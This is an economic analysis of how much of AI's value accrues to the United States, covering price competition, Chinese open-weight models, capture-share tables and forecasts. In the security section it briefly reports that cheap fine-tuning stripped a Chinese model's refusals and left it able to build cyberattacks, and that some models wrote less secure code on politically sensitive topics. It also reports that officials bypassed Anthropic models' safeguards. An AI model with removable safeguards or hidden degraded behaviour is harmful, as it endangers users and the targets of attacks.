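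The price of the best available model has fallen much less. OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023 at $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. Sacra lists Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at $10 and $50. Leaders earn most of their margin on their newest models, so the steep fall in the price of old capabilities hurts them less than it might seem.

Anthropic's prices show both patterns. In August 2025 its most expensive model, Opus 4.1, cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. Opus 5.5 is far more capable and costs 73% less, at $4 and $20. But Anthropic now also sells a higher tier, the Fable models, at two and a half times the price of Opus 5.5.

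Foreign competition is only one cause of these price cuts. In January 2025 DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, compared with $60 for o1. Five months later OpenAI cut the price of o3, a stronger model than o1, by 80% to $8. DeepSeek's low price may have contributed, but OpenAI was also competing with Google and Anthropic, and running models had become cheaper. If another American developer would have forced the same cut within weeks, a Chinese model released six months later reduces the leader's earnings only slightly.

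One measure of the effect on revenue is the roughly $600 million that lower prices cost Anthropic between the second and third quarters of 2026. In the amended prospectus, which Nolan quotes, Anthropic attributes the decrease to contractual discounts and price cuts on new model versions. Without the decrease, and with the same usage, revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%. Nolan suggests that competitors' price cuts may have caused the decrease, but Anthropic does not mention them in the passage she quotes. Large customers often negotiate discounts anyway, and lower prices probably brought some of the extra usage.

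### What a longer lead is worth

A simple model shows how much the length of a lead matters. Suppose a developer earns a margin m on monthly sales of S until an imitator catches up after L months:

earnings = m × S × L

A hypothetical leader with sales of $1 billion a month and a 40% margin would earn $2.4 billion from a six-month lead and $7.2 billion from an 18-month lead. This threefold difference assumes that sales are steady from the first day and that the margin disappears when the imitator arrives. The table shows the results when each assumption is relaxed in turn.

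| Assumption | 6-month lead | 18-month lead | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady sales, no margin after the lead | $2.4 billion | $7.2 billion | 3.0 |
| Sales start at zero and rise by $100 million a month | $0.7 billion | $6.5 billion | 9.0 |
| Steady sales, 10% margin for the rest of three years | $5.4 billion | $9.0 billion | 1.7 |

If customers adopt a new model slowly, a short lead ends before most of them have started paying. The length of the lead matters much less if customers stay with the leader after an imitator arrives, even if the leader's margin falls.

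Development costs make short leads riskier. If the model cost $3 billion to develop, the developer would profit in all three cases with an 18-month lead but lose money in the first two with a six-month lead.

### Why have the leaders' revenues kept growing?

The model seems to conflict with what has happened. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17.0 billion a year later, while Chinese models were only months behind. If a short lead were so damaging, we might expect the leaders to lose sales.

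Repeatedly regaining the lead probably explains much of this. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier between 2023 and late 2025 was American. If the developer in the example releases a new model every time an imitator catches up, it keeps its 40% margin permanently and earns $4.8 billion a year before development costs. With a six-month lead, it has to develop two models a year for $6 billion and loses $1.2 billion. With an 18-month lead and the same sales, it spends $2 billion a year on development and makes $2.8 billion.

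Rapid revenue growth doesn't show that imitators are harmless, because much of the damage they do may appear as higher research spending. Anthropic's accounts fit this, since most of its computing bill goes on research. But Anthropic would need to spend heavily on research even without Chinese competitors, because customers switch quickly between American ones. Sacra notes that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and shift work to whichever has the better model for a task.

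The leaders may also extend their lead by using their own models for research. According to Rijo, Anthropic's amended prospectus states the company "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. Chinese developers can also use AI in research, but they have weaker models and fewer chips.

A shortage of computing power also protects prices. When customers want more than suppliers can provide, even a developer with close rivals doesn't have to cut its price to cost. Anthropic's decision to rent $5.0 billion of expensive short-term capacity in the third quarter suggests that it was short of computing power, though some of that capacity may have been for research. Imitators need chips too, and Chinese developers have more trouble buying them. However, much of the extra income from higher prices goes to cloud companies and chip designers, and the protection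 would weaken if new data centres caught up with demand.

Customer trust is harder to assess. Some businesses are reluctant to send confidential data to a Chinese company, and many prefer a supplier they already know. But these preferences protect American developers less when another American company runs the Chinese model. Sacra reports that Fireworks, an American hosting company, offers Kimi K3 on servers in the United States and doesn't retain customers' data. Businesses are also becoming more careful about cost. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes the view that some open models "are as good without the price tag".

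Long contracts explain little of Anthropic's growth. At the end of September, it had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than it earned in the third quarter. Most customers could therefore leave fairly soon if they found something better.

The simplest explanation is that demand for AI has grown so fast that leaders and imitators can both sell more. We can't tell from Anthropic's growth how much it would have earned without imitators, and it might have been considerably more. I think repeated leads and growing demand are the best-supported explanations, with scarce computing helping to hold up prices in 2026. A better test would be if the leaders stopped releasing stronger models for a year while imitators continued. If repeated leads are the main explanation, the leaders' margins should then fall quickly.

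### What imitation costs the United States

The loss to the United States is usually smaller than the loss to the developer. Suppose competition forces Anthropic to cut its prices, which reduces its after-tax profit by $100 but leaves its sales volume unchanged. Americans would have received $74 to $87 of that profit, by the earlier ownership estimates. But American customers supply nearly two-thirds of revenue, so they save about $65. Leaving tax aside, the United States loses a net $9 to $22.

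If Anthropic instead loses $100 of profit because customers move to a Chinese developer, Americans lose the full $74 to $87, minus whatever American customers save by switching. Foreign imitators therefore reduce the host country's income much more when they win customers than when they only force its developers to charge less.

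## Who gains when models can be downloaded free?

When a developer lets anyone download a model, most of the benefit goes to the people and businesses that use it, and very little to the developer. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, had recurring revenue of about $300 million a year in June 2026, less than Anthropic now takes in every two days. A Chinese release can therefore help American customers and hurt American developers while bringing China little direct income.

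### What a developer gives away and what it can still sell

An open-weight release gives away a model's parameters, the numbers set during training, so users can train the model further and build it into their own products. A fully open-source release also includes the code and training data (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, *Two Loops*, 2026), but few leading developers publish these.

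A free model can still be expensive to run. Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, so a company needs a server that costs several hundred thousand dollars. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), a paper on the economics of software security, points out that users pay for computing, engineering, maintenance and testing instead of paying the developer's fee.

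Most customers would rather buy a finished service than run a model themselves. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, lists what such a service needs besides the parameters: servers, a search index, software that manages long tasks, tools such as a web browser, and promises about reliability and data. A developer that publishes its model's parameters gives away none of these, so it can still charge for them.

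But other companies can sell these models too. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to hundreds of models, 16 companies offered DeepSeek-V3 in 2025, while only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5. Within days of launching Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because it had too few servers. It published the model's parameters on July 27, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. Customers could then rent the model from an American host such as Fireworks.

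Custom work is harder for other hosting companies to take from a model's developer. Z.AI (also called Zhipu) earned about 85% of its revenue in the first half of 2025 by installing models on customers' own systems, according to its Hong Kong listing prospectus. Other companies give models away to sell something else. Nvidia's free Nemotron models encourage people to build AI products that run on its chips, and Alibaba's Qwen models bring customers to its cloud. A developer can also release one model for free and charge for another, as Alibaba did in 2025 when it offered its largest model, Qwen3-Max, only as a paid service.

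### American products built on Chinese models

In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two congressional committees published a detailed account of how American companies use Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) obtained documents and briefings from three companies:

- Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
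- DoorDash, a food delivery company, has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run.
- Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one of Moonshot's. This became public only when an outside developer recognised the underlying model.

Airbnb and DoorDash both told the committees that they had paid Chinese developers nothing, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). They spend on servers and staff instead, and any savings go to them or their customers. Anysphere, which makes Cursor, said in November 2025 that its annualised revenue had passed $1 billion. That is more than three times Moonshot's annualised revenue in June 2026, although Cursor's customers also use it to reach American models.

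Nobody knows how many other companies do the same, because free downloads create no sales records. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading repository over the preceding year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), but one download can lead to years of heavy use or to none. Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, has estimated that an American start-up using open-weight models has about an 80% chance of using a Chinese one, according to the newsletter Memorandum.

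The Chinese developers' own revenues are small. MiniMax took in about $53 million in the first nine months of 2025 and lost $512 million, much of it from revaluing its preferred shares. Z.AI took in about $27 million in the first half of that year and lost about $330 million. Both companies have probably grown a lot since then. DeepSeek publishes no accounts, and Alibaba doesn't report Qwen's revenue separately.

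Some money flows from Chinese developers to the United States. Bot Mutiny cites a Forbes report, which the committees did not confirm, that American data-labelling companies sell Chinese developers about $500 million of training data a year. If that is right, the sales exceed Moonshot's revenue.

### Why did customers keep paying for closed models?

In 2025 most customers paid far more for closed models than they would have for open ones. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) covers daily use and prices from May to September of that year on OpenRouter, which handles just under 1% of the market for API access.

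| | Closed models | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 79% | 21% |
| Share of revenue | 96% | 4% |
| Average price per million tokens | $1.86 | $0.23 |
| Score on graduate-level science questions (closed = 100) | 100 | 90 |

The average prices in the table differ by a factor of eight. Nagle and Yue's headline figure is a factor of six, which they calculate slightly differently.

The estimate of possible savings assumes that, in each week of the summer, customers switched from a closed model whenever an open one was both cheaper and better on the same test. The median saving was 70.6% of all spending on the platform. In an estimated market of $35.1 billion, that would be $24.8 billion for 2025, though other assumptions give between $20.1 billion and $48.3 billion. Customers' existing savings from using open models were only $350 million to $1.23 billion.

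The percentage is more reliable than the dollar figure. OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of about $17.6 billion in 2025, including subscriptions, which the study leaves out. Even with Google's and Microsoft's sales, $35.1 billion for API access alone looks too high. If the market was $15 billion, the possible savings were about $11 billion. Some customers could also have saved by moving from an old closed model to a newer closed one. The estimate leaves out the cost of switching, as Eastwood notes in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?*

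Whatever the right figure is, most of it is a transfer from closed developers to their customers. The world as a whole gains only if the open model does better work or uses fewer resources.

Nagle and Yue suggest that customers didn't switch because they had built their systems around one model, wanted a supplier they could hold responsible, or cared about kinds of reliability that the tests miss. They also suggest that some customers were mistaken, for example in thinking that a Chinese model on their own servers would send data to China.

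Many customers on OpenRouter have since switched to open models. Taboga estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62% of tokens in January 2026 to 23% in July, although their volume nearly tripled. Tunguz, in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, puts the open-weight share at 69%. Closed models still earn most of the money. If they cost eight times as much per token, as in 2025, their 31% of tokens brings in 78% of the revenue. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, similarly finds that closed models do the more valuable tasks and open models do cheap work in bulk.

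The price gap is also narrower for the best open models. Running a standard set of tests cost $2,437 with Kimi K3, $3,443 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $5,631 with Anthropic's Fable 5. A customer who needs nearly the best performance therefore saves 29% to 57% by choosing Kimi K3, much less than they would with a sixfold price gap.

### Who made money from open-source software?

Open-source software is an earlier example of a valuable product that anyone can copy free. Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou estimated in 2024 that rewriting the most widely used packages once would cost $4.15 billion, and that the cost would be $8.8 trillion if every company had to rewrite each package it uses. Companies spend $3.4 trillion a year on software, so Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou concluded that spending would be about 3.5 times as high without open source. The Linux Foundation's *The Economic Value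 of Open Source Software Contributions* gives a range of $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion for their $8.8 trillion estimate.

The $8.8 trillion figure greatly exaggerates what users gain, because a company wouldn't rewrite a package that it could buy. Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”*, points out that an appendix to the paper behind that figure estimates only $177 million by assuming that one company rebuilds the software and sells it. That is less than the cost of writing the software once, so it is probably too low. With estimates this far apart, the study shows that users can gain far more than a product cost to make, but not how much more.

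Linus Torvalds released Linux in Finland in 1991, and a Swedish company created the MySQL database, but American companies earned much of the income from both. IBM paid $34 billion in 2019 for Red Hat, which sells support for Linux, and Oracle now owns MySQL. Amazon built a large cloud business partly on free software it didn't own. The profit went to companies with servers and customers, as Teece's argument about complementary assets predicts. Many of the same companies can now host Chinese models.

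### Why give a model away?

Immediate income doesn't seem to explain why developers release models for free. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) fits a model of developers' decisions to data from Hugging Face, the main site for downloading models, and estimates that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. This implies that developers expect to gain later.

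The best evidence is for gains to companies that sell complements, the products that people buy to use with a free model. Alibaba's cloud revenue was about $5.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025, 34% more than a year earlier, and the company gave demand for AI as a main reason. Share price movements are also consistent with this. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Z.AI's shares fell by 35% and MiniMax's by 17%, while Alibaba's and Tencent's fell by about 1%. Taboga attributes the difference to Alibaba and Tencent having other businesses that can profit from cheap models. He warns, however, that company results, a fall in chip stocks and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran also moved prices that week.

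A company may also release a product to reduce a rival's profits. *What to share, when, and where* (2022), a set of case studies of open-source software, describes a company that wrote a replacement for an expensive supplier's product and released it to force the price down. There is less evidence that Chinese AI developers have this aim. In *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies argues that China is using state money to kill competition. But after Kimi K3's release, share prices fell most at other Chinese developers.

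Setting a standard could pay off later if businesses train their staff and build their software around one family of models. Qwen has overtaken Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family, according to Memorandum. But so far these models don't seem to lock customers in. DoorDash told the committees that it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, and that the hardest case would take up to six months.

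For governments, influence is the best-documented motive. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI system with "international influence". *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) reports that President Xi Jinping said in a July 2026 speech that countries should encourage open source, but also called for security and control. Webster concludes that China hasn't decided how to balance openness with security and control. Nagle told Eastwood that countries with little to spend will turn to open models, and that the United States could lose influence if only China supplies them.

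China also benefits at home, where factories and logistics companies can use the models cheaply. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission argues that data from this use then improves the models, and calls this a "self-reinforcing competitive advantage", according to The News' *China’s open source dominance threatens US AI lead*.

State support makes it easier to give models away. The House chairmen write that state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help Chinese developers bear their losses. Artzi cautions in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that the size of this help is very hard to measure. A low price does not prove that a model is subsidised, since efficient engineering and competition between hosts also reduce prices.

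### Security objections and the replies

The chairmen compare Chinese models to equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. American carriers bought it because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. Models could be harder to trace because a company can rename one and build it into another product.

They also object to the models themselves. Bot Mutiny reports that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned a politically sensitive topic. Z.AI's newest model can build complete cyberattacks without help, and its safeguards are easy to remove. Extra training costing an estimated $4,400 reduced the share of harmful requests it refused from about 95% to between 3% and 6%.

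Opponents of restrictions reply that American companies need cheap models they can adapt. Nearly 200 start-ups made this case in a letter to the US government, according to People's Daily Online's *Why Chinese open-source AI models are indispensable to U.S. tech players* (2026). Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026) quotes Chinese experts who expect the investigation to raise costs for American companies and consumers. Both outlets belong to the Chinese state, but Taboga reports that most American AI developers also signed a letter in July warning of the drawbacks of restrictions.

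The other reply is that downloading a model makes a company more independent. The supplier of a closed model can raise its price or withdraw it, whereas a downloaded model keeps working even if the developer changes its terms. The committees themselves accept that running a model in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending data to China.

These replies address the worry about dependence better than the worry about hidden behaviour, which remains wherever the model runs. The cyberattack objection is serious, but limits on American businesses would do little to stop attackers, who can download the same model. The committees recommend excluding Chinese models only from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. They also want the United States to develop its own competitive open-weight models.

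### How free release changes each country's share

Suppose a customer who pays $100 for a closed American model switches to an open Chinese one that does the same work for $16 on American servers. The customer saves $84, and if either model costs $16 to run, the closed model's developer loses the same amount of income. The table is based on the assumption that Americans own 80% of the developer, roughly the middle of the earlier estimates for Anthropic, and excludes tax.

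| Customers who switch | Gain to Americans | Gain to everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| All American | +$17 | −$17 |
| 65% American, like Anthropic's revenue in 2025 | −$13 | +$13 |
| All foreign | −$67 | +$67 |

The United States breaks even when the American share of customers equals the American share of the developer's owners, which is 80% here. China gains nothing from these sales unless the host or the customer pays the Chinese developer.

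If developers of closed models cut prices to compete, the American share of those models' value falls too. In the earlier example of the French firm, cutting the price from $100 to $40 would lower the ceiling on the American share from a third to 13%, assuming the resources used cost nothing. If the buyer is American, the United States keeps nearly all of the gain at either price.

For China, releasing models free lowers the capture share but may cost little income. Suppose a Chinese model is worth $60 to users in China and $40 to users abroad, after the cost of running it. If the model is free, China captures 60% of its value. Now suppose the developer charges foreign users half of what the model is worth to them, and three-quarters of them switch to another free model. Those who stay get $10 of value and pay $5 for it. China's capture share rises to 93%, but its gain rises only from $60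 to $65. A government that cares about influence might readily give up the extra $5.

These examples leave out the effect on research. Much of the income that closed developers lose would have paid for better models, so cheap imitation could eventually hurt users everywhere. This hasn't visibly happened yet, since the leading American developers are still growing fast and spending heavily on research.

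An American open-weight model would undercut closed American developers just as a Chinese one does. The committees' proposal could improve security and preserve American influence, but it wouldn't restore the profits those developers have lost.

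## What does the host's share add up to, and could it rise?

The United States receives roughly a quarter of the worldwide benefit from current use of frontier AI, with a plausible range of 18% to 51%. These figures are our own calculations, since nobody seems to have published an estimate of the host country's total share. If AI took over much of the world's office work, payments to American owners could raise the US share of world income from about 25% to about 33%. A share well above half would probably require the United States to stop the technology from spreading, which would be very hard.

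### Completing the French example

In the first section, a French firm paid $100 for an American model that was worth $300 to it, which left $200 in France. With the estimates since then, we can also divide the $100. Suppose the developer breaks even and has the mix of costs described earlier.

About $38 of the $100 is rent, and the other $62 pays for people and resources that would have earned as much elsewhere. The developer's staff receive $15 of the rent. The cloud provider makes $19 of operating profit, but $9 of that is an ordinary 10% return on the servers and buildings used for this sale, which are worth about $90 on average over their lives. The remaining $10 or so is rent. Nvidia owns little equipment, so nearly all of its $12 is rent. TSMC and SK Hynix own very expensive factories, so the table counts only half of their combined $2 as rent.

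| Who gains | Amount |
|---|---|
| The French firm | $200 |
| The developer's staff, before income tax | $15 |
| American shareholders of the cloud provider and Nvidia | $15 |
| Foreign shareholders of the same two companies | $5 |
| US government, from corporate tax at 10% | $2 |
| Chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea | $1 |
| World total | $238 |

The United States receives $32, or 13% of the gain, and France receives 84%. If the buyer were American, the United States would receive 97%. For a developer with 65% American customers, like Anthropic in 2025, the American share would be 68% if all its customers gained as much per dollar as the French firm.

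### An estimate for all current use

Including consumers lowers that figure a lot, because most of them live abroad and many pay nothing. The table combines consumers, businesses, producers and displaced workers. "Low" and "high" refer to the American share, so some of the largest dollar amounts are in the low column.

| Assumption (per year) | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain to American consumers | $280 billion | $183 billion | $90 billion |
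| American share of all consumers' gains | 16% | 20% | 29% |
| Businesses' gain per dollar they spend on AI | $1 | $2 | $5 |
| American share of businesses' gains | 45% | 55% | 65% |
| American rent and tax per $100 of sales | $30 | $32 | $34 |
| Losses of displaced Americans | $18 billion | $6 billion | $3 billion |
| Losses of displaced workers abroad | $3 billion | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| **American gain** | **$326 billion** | **$289 billion** | **$351 billion** |
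| **World gain** | **$1,840 billion** | **$1,087 billion** | **$695 billion** |
| **Capture share** | **18%** | **27%** | **51%** |

The middle figure for consumers comes from the Stanford-led survey, and the other two roughly reflect higher and lower caps on how much one person can value AI. Sales are $108 billion, the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI at their third-quarter rate. The calculation assumes that $70 billion of this comes from businesses and that total rent is $38 per $100 of sales in every column. It leaves out OpenAI's losses, treating them as an investment in later models. The least certain inputs are the gain per dollar that businesses spend, which nobody has measured well, and the losses of displaced workers abroad, which are a guess.

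The US gains around $300 billion in all three columns, or about 1% of its GDP. The capture share varies so much because estimates of foreign gains vary.

The American share of consumers' gains affects the capture share most. Raising it from 16% to 29%, with every other input at its middle value, raises the capture share from 22% to 36%. The size of American consumers' gain and the gain per dollar of business spending each move the capture share between 25% and 31%. Ownership and corporate tax, varied together across their ranges, change it by less than one percentage point because producers' rent is a small part of the total.

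Three of the choices behind the table could shift the result further:

- Using the median survey answer instead of the mean would cut American consumers' gain to $16 billion and raise the capture share to 48%.
- The world total includes people in China, who mostly use Chinese models. If they receive a quarter of foreign consumers' gains, leaving them out raises the share to 32%.
- Sales by Google, Microsoft and others are missing. Doubling sales to allow for them also gives about 32%.

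The table also counts some of the gain from using AI at work twice, under both consumers and businesses.

A smaller host would keep far less. If Anthropic and OpenAI were British, and Britain received the same income from producing AI as the United States does but only 3% of the gains to users, its capture share would be about 6%. More than half of its gain would come from production, so ownership and tax would matter much more to Britain than they do to the United States.

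### Published forecasts by country

Published forecasts mostly concern GDP, which leaves out consumer surplus. The best-known one, now mainly of historical interest, dates from 2017, five years before ChatGPT. In *AI to drive GDP gains of $15.7 trillion with productivity improvements*, the consulting firm PwC predicted that AI would raise world GDP by 14%, or $15.7 trillion, in 2030. Quartz reported that $7 trillion of this would go to China and $3.7 trillion to North America, which together is 68% of the gain. The United States would get at most 24%, since the North American figure includes other countries.

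Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, provide a better basis for comparison. They start with an estimate of how much AI could raise productivity over ten years, based on earlier simulations for Britain, and adjust it for each region:

productivity gain = benchmark gain × (preparedness × exposure) ÷ (the same product for the benchmark country) × access

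Exposure is the share of workers in jobs that overlap heavily with what AI can do. Preparedness is an index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation, and ranges from 0.35 for low-income countries to 0.77 for the United States. Access is 1 if a region can get AI technology freely.

These adjustments give the United States a productivity gain of 4.3% in an optimistic case and 1.5% in a cautious one. Cerutti and colleagues then put the gains into a model of the world economy that includes trade and investment. After ten years, US GDP is 5.4% higher in the optimistic case, compared with 4.4% in the European Union and Switzerland, 3.5% in China and 2.7% in low-income countries. (The paper's introduction gives 5.6% for the United States.)

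The United States has 25.1% of world GDP and receives about 32% of the world gain in both the optimistic and the cautious case. The paper doesn't include national shares of the gain, so the 32% is calculated using its figures for each region's share of world GDP.

| Forecast | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| PwC (2017) | 24% (all of North America) | 45% | 32% |
| Cerutti and colleagues | 32% | 14% | 54% |
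| Cerutti and colleagues, with poorer countries' access halved | 34% | 15% | 51% |

The United States would receive 32% because it is already a quarter of the world economy and many of its people work in offices, hospitals and schools where AI could help. Hosting AI developers has little to do with it. The share would be roughly the same if the best AI models came from Canada, because the economic model leaves out foreign ownership and doesn't single out the companies that sell AI.

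High wages also make an hour saved in the United States worth more. Murugan and colleagues report that average white-collar pay is $7,778 a month in the United States and $1,740 in India, after adjusting for local prices.

Newer work reaches similar conclusions but gives no better figure. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes an IMF exercise in which about 50 economists and AI experts discussed the next five years. They expected rich countries, particularly the United States, to gain disproportionately, especially if AI spread quickly. They also thought rich countries might face more political resistance because more of their workers are exposed to AI. *Artificial intelligence and growth*, a Bank for International Settlements working paper, also finds that advanced economies are likely to benefit more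 in the short run.

### Why the share could become much larger

All these forecasts assume that AI helps people work or replaces some workers. The case for a much larger American share assumes that AI can do most work by itself. Employers would then pay AI companies for work they now pay employees to do. If the employees are in France and the AI company is in California, income that used to stay in France would go to the AI company's owners.

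In Wossnig's simulation of an automated Britain, payments to the foreign owner of the AI reach 13.1% of British output. If every other country paid the same proportion to American companies, and Americans owned a little over three-quarters of those companies, the American share of world income would rise from 25% to about 33%. If the companies kept twice as much of the value, it would reach 40%. Both figures are generous because they assume that even China would buy American AI.

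A further rise would have to come from faster growth. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes how AI could speed up its own improvement by writing better AI software, designing better chips and building more chip factories. Software improves fastest because nothing physical has to be built. A country whose developers led in software could therefore pull ahead before others could react. If progress depended on chip factories, the gains would spread to the countries that have them.

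It is unclear whether such a feedback loop would keep accelerating. Barhoumi and colleagues note that an explosion isn't inevitable, because research gets harder as easy discoveries run out and people still have to check the results. They add that investors expecting extremely rapid growth would push up real interest rates, and that there was little sign of this when they wrote.

### The White House paper on a second great divergence

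In *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), the White House Council of Economic Advisers asks whether AI could open a lasting gap between countries, with the United States ahead. The title refers to the period after the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries grew much faster than the rest of the world.

The paper's strongest evidence is about investment and computing. American companies attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with $9 billion in China. The United States had about 74% of the world's AI computing capacity in May 2025, although the data behind this figure cover only 10% to 20% of the total.

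Other figures in the same paper suggest that the benefits are much less concentrated. The United States accounted for only 19% of ChatGPT traffic. Seven countries had a model among the world's top 200, and the best model from Israel, the last of the seven, was just 11 months behind the American frontier.

The paper also lists forecasts of how much AI will raise GDP, from about 1% to more than 45%. It argues that AI investment added 1.3% to US GDP at an annual rate in the first half of 2025, which seems to rule out the lowest forecasts. This argument is weak because the Bank of Italy study found that technology investment contributed only 0.3 and 0.6 percentage points in those two quarters after subtracting imports. Data centre spending also reflects what companies hope to gain, while the low forecasts are about how much more productive the economy will become.

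The economists explicitly leave out AI that could do everything people can. They cite a 2001 calculation by Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, in which such AI makes the economy grow by 45% a year. Countries could diverge most in that case, so the paper doesn't test the idea in its title. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of the 2026 Economic Report of the President, repeats the analysis and also leaves out such AI.

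### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers the possibility, which the White House economists leave out, that the leading country could come to produce more than 99% of the world's output without using force. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, calls the essay speculative.

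If two economies both grow at 3% a year, their relative size never changes. But if AI and robots can do all the work, an economy can turn its output directly into more workers, and a larger economy can do so faster. The essay uses this formula for output after t years:

Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is output at the start and k sets the overall speed. Suppose one group of countries starts with 60% of world output and the rest have 40%, and k is set so that they initially grow at 3% and 2% a year. The larger group's share rises to 69% after 20 years, 86% after 30 and 98% after 33. The formula gives infinite output shortly after year 33, so physical limits would have to slow growth before then.

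The most basic of the essay's several objections is that countries that trade freely grow as one economy. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so if every country had the same AI, the others could trade with each other and outgrow it. The leader therefore has to start with more than half of world output.

Forethought thinks AI could bring the United States to that point. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought says a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. Eight times the American share of 25% would be more than 100%, so the eightfold rise presumably applies to the ratio of American output to everyone else's. The comparison also rests on a single historical case.

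Another objection is that no country makes everything it needs. The essay argues that a leader with more than half of world output could survive a break in trade. Even if output everywhere fell to a third of its previous level, the leader would still have more than half of the total, and very fast growth would soon make up the loss.

Forethought finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection, because the leader has to discover new technologies while others can copy them. It concludes that the United States or China could probably outgrow the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop copying. That would mean blocking sales that American companies want to make, and American voters might not support impoverishing friendly democracies. Forethought thinks the United States and its allies would be more likely to do this together against authoritarian countries.

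A temporary lead could also become permanent if the leader claimed resources that nobody owns yet, above all solar energy in space. It is unclear whether a country with 60% of world output could claim much more than 60% of those resources.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thinks the essay overestimates copying, because once AI does the research, no human employees will know the secrets and there will be nobody to recruit as a spy. The commenter expects that even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world if it had a long enough head start and the others didn't attack it or cut off its trade. This is a reasonable point about research secrets, but it doesn't apply to products, which foreigners can take apart, or to commercially available models, whose outputs they can collect.

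### Keeping the best models at home

The US government has shown that it can cut foreigners off from a frontier model. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Three days later, on June 12, the government ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). The order applied even to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic said it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer.

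The stated reason was security. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that officials had found ways around the models' safeguards. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem.

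The government lifted the order in stages. Ruwitch and Simon (2026) report in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* that by June 27 the government was deciding which companies could use Anthropic's new models, and OpenAI had agreed to let it screen the users of a new model. The government removed the remaining controls on June 30. Developers also restrict models themselves. In April, Anthropic gave a preview of an earlier Mythos model only to selected organisations, so they could test and improve their defences against cyberattacks.

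The June order is weak evidence of what a lasting ban on foreigners would do, because it lasted 18 days and also stopped Americans from using the models. A rough calculation from the middle estimate above suggests that ending all foreign use of American AI would raise the capture share but make the United States poorer. American users would keep their gains, but producers would lose about a third of their sales, so the American gain would fall from $289 billion to about $277 billion a year. The capture share would rise from 27% to about 98%, because almost nobody else would gain anything.

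A ban would pay only if exclusive access let American companies win enough business from foreign rivals to earn at least $12 billion a year in extra rent, which would make up for the lost sales. That is quite possible if the models are far better than anything foreigners can get. It is much less likely if foreigners can switch to a Chinese model that is a few months behind, in which case the ban would mainly give Chinese developers more customers.

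Keeping AI from poorer countries would achieve even less. When Cerutti and colleagues halve access in their model for low-income countries and for emerging markets other than China, GDP there is about one percentage point lower. US output hardly changes. The US share of the world gain rises from 32% to about 34%, but only because other countries gain less.

### Imitation, prices and suppliers

Evidence from today's market mostly counts against a very large American share. Chinese developers are three to eight months behind on most measures, even though the United States restricts their access to chips. A lead of a few months matters little while the economy grows at 3% a year, but it would matter far more if output doubled every year.

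Competition also passes gains on to customers. Forethought gives the example of American AI that directs German workers in German factories. If only one company sold such AI, it could charge nearly the AI's full value. If several did, the German companies might keep most of the gain, and the new machines and robots would be in Germany. Several American developers now compete closely. A merger or a decisive lead by one company would probably raise the American share more than any improvement in the models.

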